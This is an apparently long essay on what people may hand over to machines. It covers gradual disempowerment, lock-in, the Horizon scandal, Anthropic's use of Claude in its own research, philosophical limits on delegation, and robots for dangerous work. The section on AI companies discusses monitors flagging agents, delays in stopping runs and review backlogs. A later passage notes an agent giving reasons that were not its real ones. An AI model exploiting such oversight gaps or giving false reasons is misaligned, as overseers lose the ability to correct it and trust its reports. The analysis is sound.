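A stronger objection is that if AI systems do what their owners want, the owners still decide what the systems are for. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, set out the basis of this objection in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He suggested that people with comparable resources and their own AI could use any strategy that an AI system with other goals could use to gain influence. An owner could let AI run her company as ruthlessly as competition required and spend the profits on whatever she valued.

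This reply assumes that companies have profits left to spend. If competition is so intense that any company spending money on human purposes falls behind, an owner controls her company only in name. If competition is less intense, as it is in most industries, she keeps real control. Either way, the reply applies only to people who own something. People who live by their work would have to rely on the owners or the state.

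Many critics expect the state to step in. Kulveit answered them in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025). In his experience, people told about the economic problem say that politics will solve it, and when asked about politics they look for the solution somewhere else. Others leave the problem to future AI. He compares this to a shell game, in which the pea is always under another cup. The comparison is fair if all the institutions weaken together. But while one institution still works, it is reasonable to rely on it to correct another, as when regulators restrained the trading programs after traders could not.

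Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist that each step from delegation to permanent disempowerment needs its own argument. They argue that people can delegate a great deal without being permanently disempowered, because they may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the machine, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how these might disappear, but no society has yet gone through the whole sequence. The paper's claim that the loss would be irreversible therefore depends heavily on whether people keep other ways of doing the work.

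### When refusing costs too much

People can accept a machine's goals without agreeing with them. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, call this induced acceptance. Their simplest example is a woman who joins a social network because all her friends use it. The company designed the network to keep her looking at the screen, but she would rather meet her friends outdoors. She puts up with the company's goal because leaving would be even worse for her.

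Loi and Spielkamp describe an employee who ranks job applicants with software that does not suit every case. She still has the right to disagree with it, but her managers encourage her to use it and she has too little time to assess the applicants herself, so she sees little alternative. If she works for a public body, a rejected applicant may be entitled to an explanation from her but not from the managers or developers whose choices left her in this position.

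Refusing to keep using a system usually becomes more expensive over time. In the first year of a benefits office's new software, the staff, paper records and old procedures are still there, and returning to them might cost £200,000. Ten years later the assessors have retired and the records exist only in the supplier's format, so leaving might cost £4 million. Suppose the supplier then changes the software to favour claims it can close quickly, which does £300,000 of harm a year. The office would have recovered the first-year cost of leaving within eight months, but recovering the current cost would take more than thirteen years, so the office will probably stay. The supplier can change what the office does without anyone there agreeing to it, as long as the harm stays below the cost of leaving.

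The British Post Office introduced its Horizon accounting system around 1999 in branches run by subpostmasters, who were independent contractors. When Horizon showed a shortfall in a branch, the Post Office made the subpostmaster pay it. In 2019 a High Court judge, Peter Fraser, found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. Subpostmasters could not record in Horizon that they disputed a figure, and they had to accept it in some form before moving on to the next accounting period. They could telephone a helpline, but they could not examine all of the underlying data. More than 900 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon evidence.

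Horizon is a clear example of the loss of alternatives. The subpostmasters paid because the Post Office enforced Horizon's figures and the courts believed them. Software alone could not have made them pay. They had weeks to object, and many were sure the figures were wrong, so lack of time and fascination don't explain why they paid, and neither does competition. They were subordinate to an institution that used the machine, much as officials are when their managers require them to sign whatever a machine recommends.

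Institutions can keep an alternative available, or recover one, if somebody still knows how it works. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, about ten years after dropping it, partly because an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. It could draw on the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching it.

### AI companies and their own systems

AI companies are now a test of all three processes, because they are handing much of the work of building AI to AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of how much of this work the company's model, Claude, does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete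 most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised. In more than 90 percent of the work, Claude at least did large parts of the task under close human direction. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

Anthropic produced these figures itself, partly with Claude. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records from July 2026, and Claude models investigated each task and rated how much of it AI had done. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. The rise is probably too large to be explained by the ratings alone, but the exact percentage deserves little weight. The average can also hide extremes, since, as Pistillo and colleagues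 point out, Claude could lead every task in one line of research while people remain involved in most of the others.

The index measures who does the work but not whether a supervisor can refuse the result, and her authority depends on that. Pistillo and colleagues find that people still set the overall direction and make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. In one Anthropic project, however, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful work left for people was choosing the direction.

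The companies' supervisors do sometimes run out of time. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which an automatic monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run, so most of the delay came after a person was already looking. As a rough guide to what an agent can do in that time, Mint reports Anthropic figures of about 30,000 agents at work at any one time and more than a billion decisions in August, or about 45 an hour for each agent. At that rate, an agent would make roughly 125 decisions before anyone stopped it. The company's authority was still more than nominal, because it did eventually stop the run.

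A large incident would be harder to handle. If monitors flagged 5,000 cases and people went on reviewing about 50 a week, as they do at Anthropic, clearing the backlog would take almost two years. Reviewers would surely work faster in an emergency, but Pistillo and colleagues doubt this would be enough.

There is also evidence that human steps slow the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's finding that Claude's sessions spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. Without the waiting, a session could finish up to five times as fast, although research as a whole would speed up less because people can run many sessions at once. Companies therefore have an incentive to drop the human step, but this evidence does not show that any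 company has lost its position by keeping one.

Anthropic behaves much like a company under competitive pressure. According to The Next Web, Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would only change who leads. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down, while the company was speeding up. A company might act this way because it wanted everyone to slow down but dared not do so alone, or because it merely wanted to appear responsible.

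The best outside evidence about the pace comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

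This is still some way from a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI would improve AI faster and faster without people. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that researchers remain in control and that most of the speed-up comes from their use of AI as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish interpreted METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Doubling the speed of research once is also different from a process in which each improvement leads to a larger one.

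The doubling is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The benchmarks also favour tasks with clear answers. Anthropic's employees guessed in informal polls that its latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because speeding up employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

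METR saw no major obstacle to further acceleration in the next 12 months, though Infobae adds that METR was not confident about this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi suggests, from what he calls a naive extrapolation, that AI may be able to build its own successors in less than a year, but one year's acceleration at one company is limited evidence for that.

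Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the removal, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. If he is right, competition also makes it harder for the public to judge how much authority people at these companies still have.

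None of this shows that Anthropic's staff can no longer work without Claude. Most of them presumably learned to do research before it could help them, and the company could still assign people to tasks that it now gives to agents. But Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude now writes more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its own software, which makes it harder to stop using Claude. Anthropic could find out how much harder by having a few teams work without it for a month.

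## What a person may not hand over: the argument from human nature

An institution can guard against people losing their skills or having authority in name only if it is willing to pay for practice, time and a second way of doing the work. Dominique Lambert thinks some decisions should stay with people even then, because of what a human person is. This is an anthropological limit, meaning one based on an account of human nature, which philosophers call "anthropology".

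In his study for the Caritas in Veritate Foundation, Lambert bases the limit on a "principle of anthropological non-contradiction". People who develop a technology to serve human beings contradict themselves if it destroys or diminishes those human beings in some way, such as in their bodies, minds or relationships. The principle binds only people who have that aim, so a casino that installs machines to keep gamblers in their seats does not violate it, though it still wrongs them.

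Taken literally, the principle forbids too much. An anaesthetic removes a patient's consciousness, and almost every tool weakens some ability. It is also unclear how a technology could make anyone less of a person. In Traces' *The machine of the world*, an interviewer asked the psychoanalyst Miguel Benasayag what remains of people once they have handed functions to machines, and he answered, "Everything remains." If he is right, a machine can at most prevent people from acting as persons. The principle is easier to defend if it condemns a technology only when it prevents this in the very matter it should help with. It would then allow the anaesthetic, because the patient chose it and will wake up, but not software that officials have to obey.

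### Four features of a person

Lambert describes the person by four features, without claiming that the list is complete. One of them, that persons show themselves in their acts, comes from *Person and Act* by Karol Wojtyła, the Polish philosopher who became Pope John Paul II. People may use machines to carry out an act, but Lambert thinks their lives become absurd if they can no longer say why they are acting, or act only on a machine's instructions. This rules out any delegation that leaves a person with no reason for acting except the machine's output. An official who has to sign whatever the software recommends, for example, can give a claimant no other reason for the decision. Lambert applies the point mainly to innovating machines, but the official would be in the same position if the software looked up the answer in a fixed table. The prohibition does not cover most daily tasks, such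 as washing dishes, because they reveal little about the person who does them.

Persons also bear responsibility for what they do. Lambert follows Immanuel Kant, who defined a person as someone to whom we can impute actions, and a thing as something to which we cannot. Lambert therefore rejects any arrangement that hides the person responsible behind a machine. He also rejects giving robots legal personality. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have to make good any damage they caused. The Catholic bishops of the European Union objected that responsibility requires freedom, which is more than autonomy. The Parliament dropped the idea in 2020. A fund that pays victims quickly is good in itself, and it hides who is responsible only if manufacturers can pay into it and then stop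 answering questions.

Persons also live in fraternal relation with one another. Lambert draws here on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom ethics begins in the encounter with another person's face. Lambert values a person's ability to step outside an established bureaucratic, legal or algorithmic framework to make room for someone it would otherwise break. This forbids leaving people entirely to machines in matters on which their lives depend. A claimant whose payments have stopped must be able to reach someone with the power to intervene, not just a helpline whose staff can change nothing. Lambert compares living only among machines to living among concrete and asphalt with no plants.

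Finally, people can feel compassion and forgive. According to the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, forgiveness gives people more than they are owed, so it falls outside the logic of equivalence that governs justice. Lambert concludes that no law or algorithm can capture it. A program that cancelled one debt in ten at random would not be forgiving anyone. He therefore wants people to keep making the decisions in which mercy is possible. He is thinking mainly of war, but the argument also applies to debt collection. A bailiff who sees children's coats in the hall may agree to come back next month, whereas an automatic deduction would take the money anyway. Of these features, this one gives the weakest reason to keep people in charge of civilian decisions, because bailiffs can also be cruel and many debtors would prefer the deduction.

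Acting and answering for one's acts concern the person who delegates, while fraternity and compassion concern the person affected by the decision. A delegation can preserve one pair and lose the other. For example, a minister who thoroughly understands an automated benefits system and defends it in parliament every week has kept her responsibility, even though claimants never deal with a person.

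### Going beyond the rule

Lambert also argues from the nature of judgement. Suppose a rule says that claimants must sign a form at the office by Friday, and one of them spends that Friday in hospital. The rule exists to stop people from claiming in someone else's name, and a nurse can confirm who she is. An official who stops her benefit has followed the rule and defeated its purpose. Aristotle called the correction of a law in cases that its wording failed to foresee "equity", and compared it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to fit the stone. He also separated practical judgement from mathematics, observing that young people can be excellent geometers but lack the experience of particular cases that judgement requires. Ricoeur, in a similar spirit, saw the judge as the person who humanises the law. As a series of steps, the argument runs:

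1. No set of rules foresees every case, and in some cases following a rule defeats its purpose.
2. In such a case, applying the rule well means going beyond it for the sake of that purpose.
3. No further rule can tell people when to do this, because it would have unforeseen cases of its own.
4. A machine can only follow rules, including rules for inventing rules.
5. Therefore a machine cannot always apply rules well, and people should not hand over decisions in which such cases arise.

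The fourth premise is the weak one, because it changes the meaning of "rule". A language model runs on arithmetical instructions, but it receives the rule about signing by Friday as text, like the news that the claimant is in hospital. A current model would very probably suggest an exception. Its arithmetic does not prevent this, just as the chemistry of nerve cells does not prevent an official from bending a rule. The argument was much stronger against programs in which engineers had written every rule by hand.

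Lambert replies that people can break a rule well only if they have grasped its meaning, and that a program has no such grasp. That may be true, but an office mainly needs to know whether the program makes the right exceptions, and it can test this on old hardship cases. The test will be least informative about the strangest cases, because there are few of them to test on. That is a good reason to send those cases to a person for now, though the reason depends on how well present machines perform.

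Part of the argument would hold even if machines improved. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) considers choices that the available reasons do not settle. For example, an office may have one place left on a training scheme and two applicants with equally good but different claims to it. Neither long experience nor a more accurate machine would reveal the correct answer, because there isn't one. People can reasonably ask that someone make the choice and stand by it, and even if the office tossed a coin, someone would have to decide to do that.

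### Dubarle's machine and the creative mind

Lambert's other supporting argument comes from Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and philosopher of science. Dubarle had written about Norbert Wiener's cybernetics in *Le Monde* in 1948, under a headline that asked whether it led towards a "machine for governing". In 1950 he published an article asking whether thinking machines existed. From the passages that Lambert quotes, his reasoning can be set out like this:

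1. Before a machine exists, a mind has to conceive it, fix its powers and give it its rules.
2. So a machine produces whatever it produces by rules that came from a mind, even when these are rules for changing its rules.
3. A mind can place any given facts within a wider range of possibilities than the one it started from.
4. To create is to widen the range of possibilities, whereas to innovate is to find something new within it.
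5. Therefore a machine can innovate but cannot create.

For learned systems, the first premise is only half true, because engineers direct the learning but do not write the rules by which the finished system plays or translates. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could also beat everyone who had built it. In any case, coming first in time proves little, since a pupil can go beyond the first rules her teacher gave her. Dubarle himself thought this part of the argument was incomplete without the point about widening possibilities.

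Mathematics is a fair test of that point, because people can check a result without knowing how anyone found it. In 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a program, a scoring procedure keeps the versions that do best, and the cycle repeats. This is close to Lambert's description of a self-programmable machine. AlphaEvolve found a method, which nobody at the company had known, for multiplying two four-by-four tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The method taught in schools needs 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 shortcut, applied twice, needs 49.

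Dubarle could call this innovation, since people had posed the problem and written the scoring procedure. That answer is harder to give for open conjectures, some of which AI systems have since proved. A proof either works or fails, so nobody can write a scoring procedure that gives the machine a higher score as it gets closer. Still, mathematicians had stated the conjectures. Italian algebraists in the sixteenth century did something closer to creation in Dubarle's sense when they decided to calculate with square roots of negative numbers, which changed what could count as a number. But most mathematicians have minds and never do anything like this. The argument also gives no reason why a machine couldn't propose such a concept, since people too start with concepts they got from others. Lambert concedes that "machines of a new kind" may get around some limits of the formal languages in which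 people program them.

Dubarle's defenders can still cite his claim that a machine has symbolic power "only through delegation". On this view, AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications are a discovery because people wanted a shorter method and could recognise one. Without those people, there would be only electrical activity in a device. Pakaluk (2026), in *Contradictions in Natural and in Artificial Intelligence*, argues similarly that AI is a model of the speech of people who are trying to understand the world, and that it cannot genuinely contradict itself. Someone who notices that she has promised to be in two places at once feels that she has to give something up, whereas when a language model's outputs conflict, its developers may train it further. The contrast is less sharp than it was, since models working on a proof now often find a contradiction in their own draft and repair it, though it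 is unclear what this amounts to.

No new theorem could refute this reply, but for that reason it also gives no grounds to expect that a machine will do a task badly. It supports a narrower limit, that people have to want the result and decide what it is for. A diplomat could take an excellent peace proposal from a machine without violating that limit.

### Who answers for the harm

People who reject Lambert's picture of the person often end up with similar limits. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias started from the ordinary view that a person is responsible for what a machine does only if he knows enough about its behaviour and can control it. If a machine keeps learning in use, its maker and operator may lack both the knowledge and the control. Nobody can then fairly be held responsible for some of the harm it does, and philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Robert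 Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007) after considering who could be held responsible. He argued that the programmers may have warned that the weapon would make mistakes, that the commander could not predict its choice of target, and that the weapon itself cannot be punished because it cannot suffer.

Porter answers the argument by tracing responsibility to the people who decided to delegate, even though they later lacked knowledge and control. They are to blame if their purpose did not justify the decision. Suppose a clinic uses diagnostic software that keeps learning from its patients, and the software misses a tumour. The clinic's director could not have foreseen that mistake, but she knew that nobody could foresee the software's mistakes, and she could have bought a version that doesn't change. Similarly, a man who lets a strange dog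 loose in a park is responsible if it bites a child, even though he had no idea it would bite that child.

Radanliev (2026), in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, supports the same view with much older examples, including Talos, the bronze guardian of Crete in Greek myth, and the Golem, the clay protector of Jewish folklore that people could override. He argues that the ethical risk comes from people displacing their own responsibility onto an artefact, not from machine autonomy. These stories can show how long people have thought this way, but not that someone always meets the conditions for blame.

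Those conditions are hardest to meet when many people each contribute a little. AIhub describes an "accountability vacuum" around AI agents, in which no single actor controls the whole chain, the agents act faster than people can intervene, and the law was written for human decisions taken one after another. In the clinic's case, the developer, the company that installed the software, the director and the doctor may each have taken a reasonable risk, even though the patient died. This can also happen without machines, and the law often deals with it by making someone pay whether or not they were at fault. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), John Danaher welcomes some responsibility gaps, since they can relieve people of the moral burden of choosing when every option is terrible.

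The responsibility gap is therefore real but narrower than Matthias thought. There may be no one who can fairly be blamed, but institutions can decide in advance who will pay and who must explain. The argument more clearly supports requiring them to do this than imposing a ban.

Lambert agrees with critics of the gap that a person who commits a crime through an intermediary is still responsible for it, so their argument does not refute him. He fears that the people responsible will blame a malfunction, commission expert reports and prolong the trial until nobody is convicted. Porter's argument shows that the director is answerable, but the patient's family would still have to prove it in court.

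### Decisions that nobody can mark right or wrong

In *What machines shouldn't do* (2025), the philosopher Scott Robbins argues that people ask how to control a machine before they have decided which outputs to delegate to it. He thinks they must decide that first, and that they should not delegate evaluations. People can in principle check a descriptive output, such as a finding that a growth is cancerous. An evaluative output applies a value, as when a camera system labels someone in a station "suspicious" or a program reports that a claim ought to fail.

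Fraud detection illustrates the limit on what a person may hand over to a machine. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is fraudulent, *W* the harm of refusing an honest claimant, and *L* the harm of paying a dishonest one. Refusing does less expected harm than paying only if *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *L*). If refusing an honest claimant is nine times as bad as paying a dishonest one, the office should refuse only when *p* is above 90 percent. If it is nineteen times as bad, the threshold is 95 percent. The office would therefore refuse a claim with a 92 percent probability of fraud under the first threshold but pay it under the second.

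The office can use past cases to check how well the program estimates *p*, but not to determine how bad it is to refuse an honest person. Lambert similarly writes that people can calculate a level of risk but cannot turn the decision to accept it into an algorithm. A program could infer a ratio from officials' past decisions, but it would then apply those officials' values, and the office would still have to decide whether to keep them.

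Robbins gives several reasons for his limit. Nobody can measure how well a machine evaluates, because there are no agreed right answers to check it against. Machines lack the moral agency that evaluating requires. A machine that evaluated could also change what people value. And people judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, which Robbins thinks contemporary AI cannot supply. In an interview with Delta, Delft University of Technology's news platform, he applied this to the scandal that had just brought down the Dutch government, in which the tax authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud. In his view, someone who asks why the state is accusing her is entitled to an explanation, so the accusation must not come from a machine that cannot give one.

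The point about measurement also applies to people. Schools check human examiners by comparing their marks with a panel's, which shows that the examiners agree with the panel but not that the panel is right. Robbins's argument therefore depends a good deal on the claim about reasons. Language models now give reasons fluently, but these may not be the reasons that produced the output. In the trial with the farming cooperative, the agent argued well for whichever method the coin toss had selected, so the analysts could not have learned from its arguments why it preferred that method.

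Cox (2026) argues that the demand for explanation is no reason to prefer judges to machines, because judges cannot provide the kind of explanation that people demand of machines either. Cox also thinks that uncertainty about norms weakens the opposite case, that machines would make better decisions, presumably because there is no agreed standard of "better". The objection about explanation is strong, but it does not affect the reason that Joanna Bryson gives in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). A judge has a duty to ground her decision in law, and she cannot do so with an approximation of earlier cases that she does not know. A system that found her the real cases would be perfectly acceptable.

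Kerr and Millar argue in *Delegation, Relinquishment, and Responsibility* that the evidence can require people to give decision-making authority to expert robots that consistently outperform them, especially when time is short. This conflicts with Robbins less than it seems to, because "consistently better" has a clear meaning only where somebody can tell right answers from wrong ones. Many decisions combine questions of that kind with questions that have no checkable answer. If surgery would give a patient with throat cancer a better chance of survival but cost him his voice, a machine may well estimate that chance better than any surgeon, but the patient should decide whether keeping his voice is worth the greater risk of dying.

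### What the Vatican has taught since

The Catholic Church has since taken up most of Lambert's themes in its own documents. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note from the Vatican departments responsible for doctrine and for culture, holds that only a human being is a moral agent, and concludes that people who use AI for a task and follow its results are "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated". This is close to Porter's answer to the responsibility gap. The note asks for accountability at each stage, from development to use, and warns people against depending too heavily on AI for their decisions. It does not classify machines as Lambert does or set a limit at the innovating ones.

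The note puts more emphasis on the body. It argues that human intelligence grows out of experiences such as an illness, an embrace of reconciliation or a sunset, and that no device that works only with data can match them. For the same reason, it denies that an AI application can feel empathy. It is less absolute about judgement, stating only that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment". The word "currently" limits this claim to present machines, whereas the claim about moral agency has no such limit.

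According to *Antiqua et Nova*, a person's dignity does not depend on abilities, so an unconscious patient has as much of it as anyone. The Church can therefore avoid defining human beings by whatever machines cannot yet do, a mistake that Benasayag also describes. People who accept that definition will have to narrow it with every new model. But if people keep their dignity whatever they hand over, dignity alone cannot determine which tasks they should keep. The note has to base that choice on responsibility and relationships.

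The Vatican's later *Quo vadis, humanitas* (2026) comes closer to stating a limit on delegation. It describes being a person as a gift that becomes a "non-transferable task" of shaping one's own identity. This restates Lambert's claim about acts, and it is true in a fairly plain sense. For example, a machine that drafts a man's letter to his estranged daughter cannot become a better father for him.

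Pope Leo XIV then made AI the subject of an encyclical, a form of papal letter with much greater authority than a note from Vatican departments. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of industrial workers, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). According to a commentary also entitled *Magnifica Humanitas*, the substantive change is in the scope and authority of the teaching, since AI is no longer an appendix to the Church's social doctrine. That matters a great deal to Catholics, but greater authority gives other people no new reason to agree.

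### Whose human nature, and whose decision?

Others may well reject the account of the person that the limit depends on. Someone who thinks free will is an illusion will not accept Lambert's view of responsibility, and Buddhists have traditionally denied that there is a lasting self. But Travagnin (2026) argues in *An Asian Reading of "Antiqua et Nova"* that the note's treatment of intelligence and relationality as defining features of humanity has parallels in Buddhist and Confucian thought. This is evidence that Catholics are not alone in their concern with relationships, but it doesn't show agreement about the soul or about what people may delegate.

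The choice of features also matters more than Lambert admits. If he had included work as a feature of persons, his principle might have ruled out washing machines, and without compassion on the list it would hardly have applied to automatic debt collection. Responsibility is the least contested feature on his list, because almost every legal system already assumes that people can answer for what they do.

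Another difficulty is that human decision-makers often fail to show these features. An official who signs fifty claims in a morning reveals little of herself and may never have met a claimant. Suppose 1,000 people qualify each year for a discretionary hardship payment, and tired officials notice 300 of them. A program that searches the files for signs of hardship would notice 700. Rejecting the program for the sake of compassion would leave 400 people without money that a compassionate official would have given them.

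Lambert could answer that an official who ignores hardship has failed at something, so people can appeal to her, shame her or replace her, while a program has no compassion to appeal to. That is a reason to keep an official, but the program can still find the 700 files and leave the decision to her. The four features are most persuasive as a description of what officials should have the time and power to do, and an office that cares about them has to provide that time and power whether or not it uses a machine.

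It is harder to see how a limit on what persons may hand over applies to an institution. A ministry has no face and cannot feel pity, and it worked by rules long before it had computers. If it is an affront to human beings for a legal fiction to bear liability, then companies, which are already legal persons, are an affront too. CAPP France's *Artificial Intelligence in the Light of the Social Teaching of the Church* (2026) gives a reasonable answer to the comparison with companies. When Britain passed its Limited Liability Act in 1855, a company had an identified purpose, and no lawyer thought it imitated a human being. An AI system may have no fixed purpose, explicit governance or clear boundaries, so a patient with a wrong diagnosis would not know whom to hold responsible. One could add that a court can question a company's directors.

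The limit can still apply to institutions through the people involved. A ministry decides only when a person decides for it, and the people its decisions affect may need someone to hear them. Lambert's case for fraternal relation applies especially strongly to a ministry, because a claimant cannot go to a different one.

### Limits that better machines would not remove

Some of these limits would disappear if machines improved, and others would not. We can tell them apart by imagining that the decision is handed to another person who is wise, honest and competent. If even that would be wrong, improving the machine will not help. For example, a man cannot send a friend to forgive his brother for him, however forgiving the friend is. He may let the friend or a machine suggest the words, but he has to mean them himself.

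Public office works in a similar way. A judge may not hand her verdict to a colleague, even a brilliant one, because the public gave the power to her. Lawyers have an old maxim that a delegate may not delegate further. This rule does not depend on a theory of human nature, and it binds institutions directly, although a legislature can change who holds the power.

| What people keep | Why | Would a better machine change this? |
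|---|---|---|
| Forgiving, promising, giving consent | The act counts only if the person concerned performs it | No |
| Choosing the purpose, and how much each kind of error matters | No record of accuracy can settle it | No |
| A power that belongs to a particular office | The holder has no right to pass it on | No, but a new law could |
| Taking the blame | Only a moral agent can deserve it | Only if machines became moral agents |
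| Recognising when a rule should give way | Machines may miss unusual cases | Yes |
| Giving the reasons for a decision | A machine's stated reasons may not be its real ones | Yes |
| Finding new ideas | Dubarle thought that only minds could create | Yes, and it partly has |

Whether a person can hand over blame to a machine is disputed. *Antiqua et Nova* and Lambert hold that no machine can be a moral agent, while some philosophers think one could one day qualify. Even if one did, it would answer for its own acts, as a human employee does, and the person who gave it the work would still have to answer for delegating it.

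The limits in the top rows cover few of the tasks that people want to delegate. A benefits office can still let a machine read files, estimate probabilities, draft letters and, once the machine is good enough, handle ordinary claims from start to finish. But a person with the authority to do so must still decide what the benefit is for and how many honest claimants the office is prepared to refuse.

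## Machines that take over dangerous work

People can decide to clear a minefield and have a machine do the clearing. When a job may kill whoever does it, using a machine directly protects a life, and some objections to delegation become weak. For example, keeping deminers skilled with a probe doesn't justify letting them lose their legs. Mines also endanger people who never chose to do this work. According to *Landmine Monitor 2024*, the yearly survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 5,757 people in 2023, most of them civilians. A machine that clears a field a month sooner also protects the farmers who would have crossed it that month.

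Commanders can send machines into danger that they should not ask people to face. During the fire at Notre-Dame in April 2019, the Paris fire brigade pulled its firefighters out of the nave for fear of a collapse and sent in a remote-controlled robot with a water cannon. If the vault had fallen on the robot, the brigade would have lost equipment, but no one in the nave would have been killed.

Lambert's principle of anthropological non-contradiction supports delegation here, because the work itself destroys people's bodies. Lambert wants research on machines that can operate by themselves "while serving and respecting the human person". He mentions an aircraft that takes over when its pilots have a physical or mental breakdown, and robots that explore parts of space people cannot reach.

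A machine might take over from a pilot in two very different situations. In 2005 the crew of a Helios Airways flight passed out from lack of oxygen, and the aircraft flew on until it ran out of fuel and crashed, killing 121 people. A machine that landed the plane would not have taken control from anyone able to use it. In 2015 a Germanwings copilot locked his captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain, killing 150. To stop him, a machine would have had to overrule a pilot who was awake and giving commands, and a machine with that power could also overrule a sane pilot by mistake.

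Aircraft makers already sell Garmin's Autoland, a system that can choose an airport, radio controllers and land a small aircraft if the pilot collapses. In December 2025 it landed a twin-engined King Air near Denver after the cabin lost pressure. The operator said both pilots were conscious and had chosen to leave the system on, so they delegated the landing and could have taken back control.

Space exploration needs autonomy because of communication delays. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a driver on Earth who saw a rover approaching a ledge would be too late to stop it. Scientists chose where the Perseverance rover should go, but its own navigation software assessed the route for 88 percent of the 17.7 km it drove in its first Martian year, Vandi Verma and colleagues reported in *Science Robotics* (2023).

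When work is dangerous, a person can often do it from a safe distance by remote control. The danger justifies letting the machine choose its own actions only if the link is too slow or may fail, or if the person cannot act in time. This also applies to armed systems. The operator of a remotely piloted drone is already out of range, so protecting the operator is not by itself a reason to let the drone choose its own actions.

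### Three ways to survey a reactor building

Three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan melted down after the tsunami of March 2011, leaving parts of their buildings too radioactive for people to work in for long. Keiji Nagatani and colleagues (2013) described how operators surveyed the buildings with Quince, a tracked robot that could climb stairs. It trailed a communication cable, because thick concrete walls blocked radio signals. On 20 October 2011 the operators drove Quince to the fifth floor of the Unit 2 building and measured the radiation there. The cable failed on the way back, and they had to abandon the robot on the third floor.

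More autonomy might have saved it. The table compares Quince's remote operation with two imaginary robots that do the same survey.

| | Remote operation | Supervised autonomy | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who steers | The operator | The robot | The robot |
| Who chooses the next room | The operator | The operator | The robot |
| If the link fails | The robot is stranded | The robot retraces its path | The robot continues the survey |
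| What people keep | Every movement | The route and the power to stop | The purpose, the limits set beforehand and the use of the results |

Supervision suits this task unusually well. A robot that stops in a corridor is usually safe there, so the operator can take ten minutes to study a picture before letting it continue. Full autonomy would make sense in rooms that no cable or signal can reach, if a wrong move could damage only the robot. It would be much harder to justify for a robot that handles melted fuel, because a mistake might spread radioactive material that workers would later have to clean up.

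*Human augmentation, not replacement* (Dégallier-Rochat, Kurpicz-Briki and colleagues, 2022) divides machines by who selects the action and who develops the method for carrying it out. The paper argues that people gain power when they select the action and risk becoming mechanical themselves when the machine selects it. That is a fair warning about a factory where workers follow a robot's pace, but it hardly applies to a robot alone in a reactor building, where nobody takes orders from it. The paper also claims that people will always have to define a machine's intentions. This fits all three columns of the table, but it is a weak reassurance, because someone can define the purpose of a survey and still be unable to stop it.

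The plant's owner, TEPCO, still relies on remote operation for the most delicate work. In November 2024 it recovered its first sample of melted fuel with a telescopic device that looked like a fishing rod. The sample weighed about 0.7 grams, out of an estimated 880 tonnes. The reasonable argument for more autonomy is that the work could finish sooner, since remote control already keeps the operators away from the fuel.

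### Taking the controls for a few seconds

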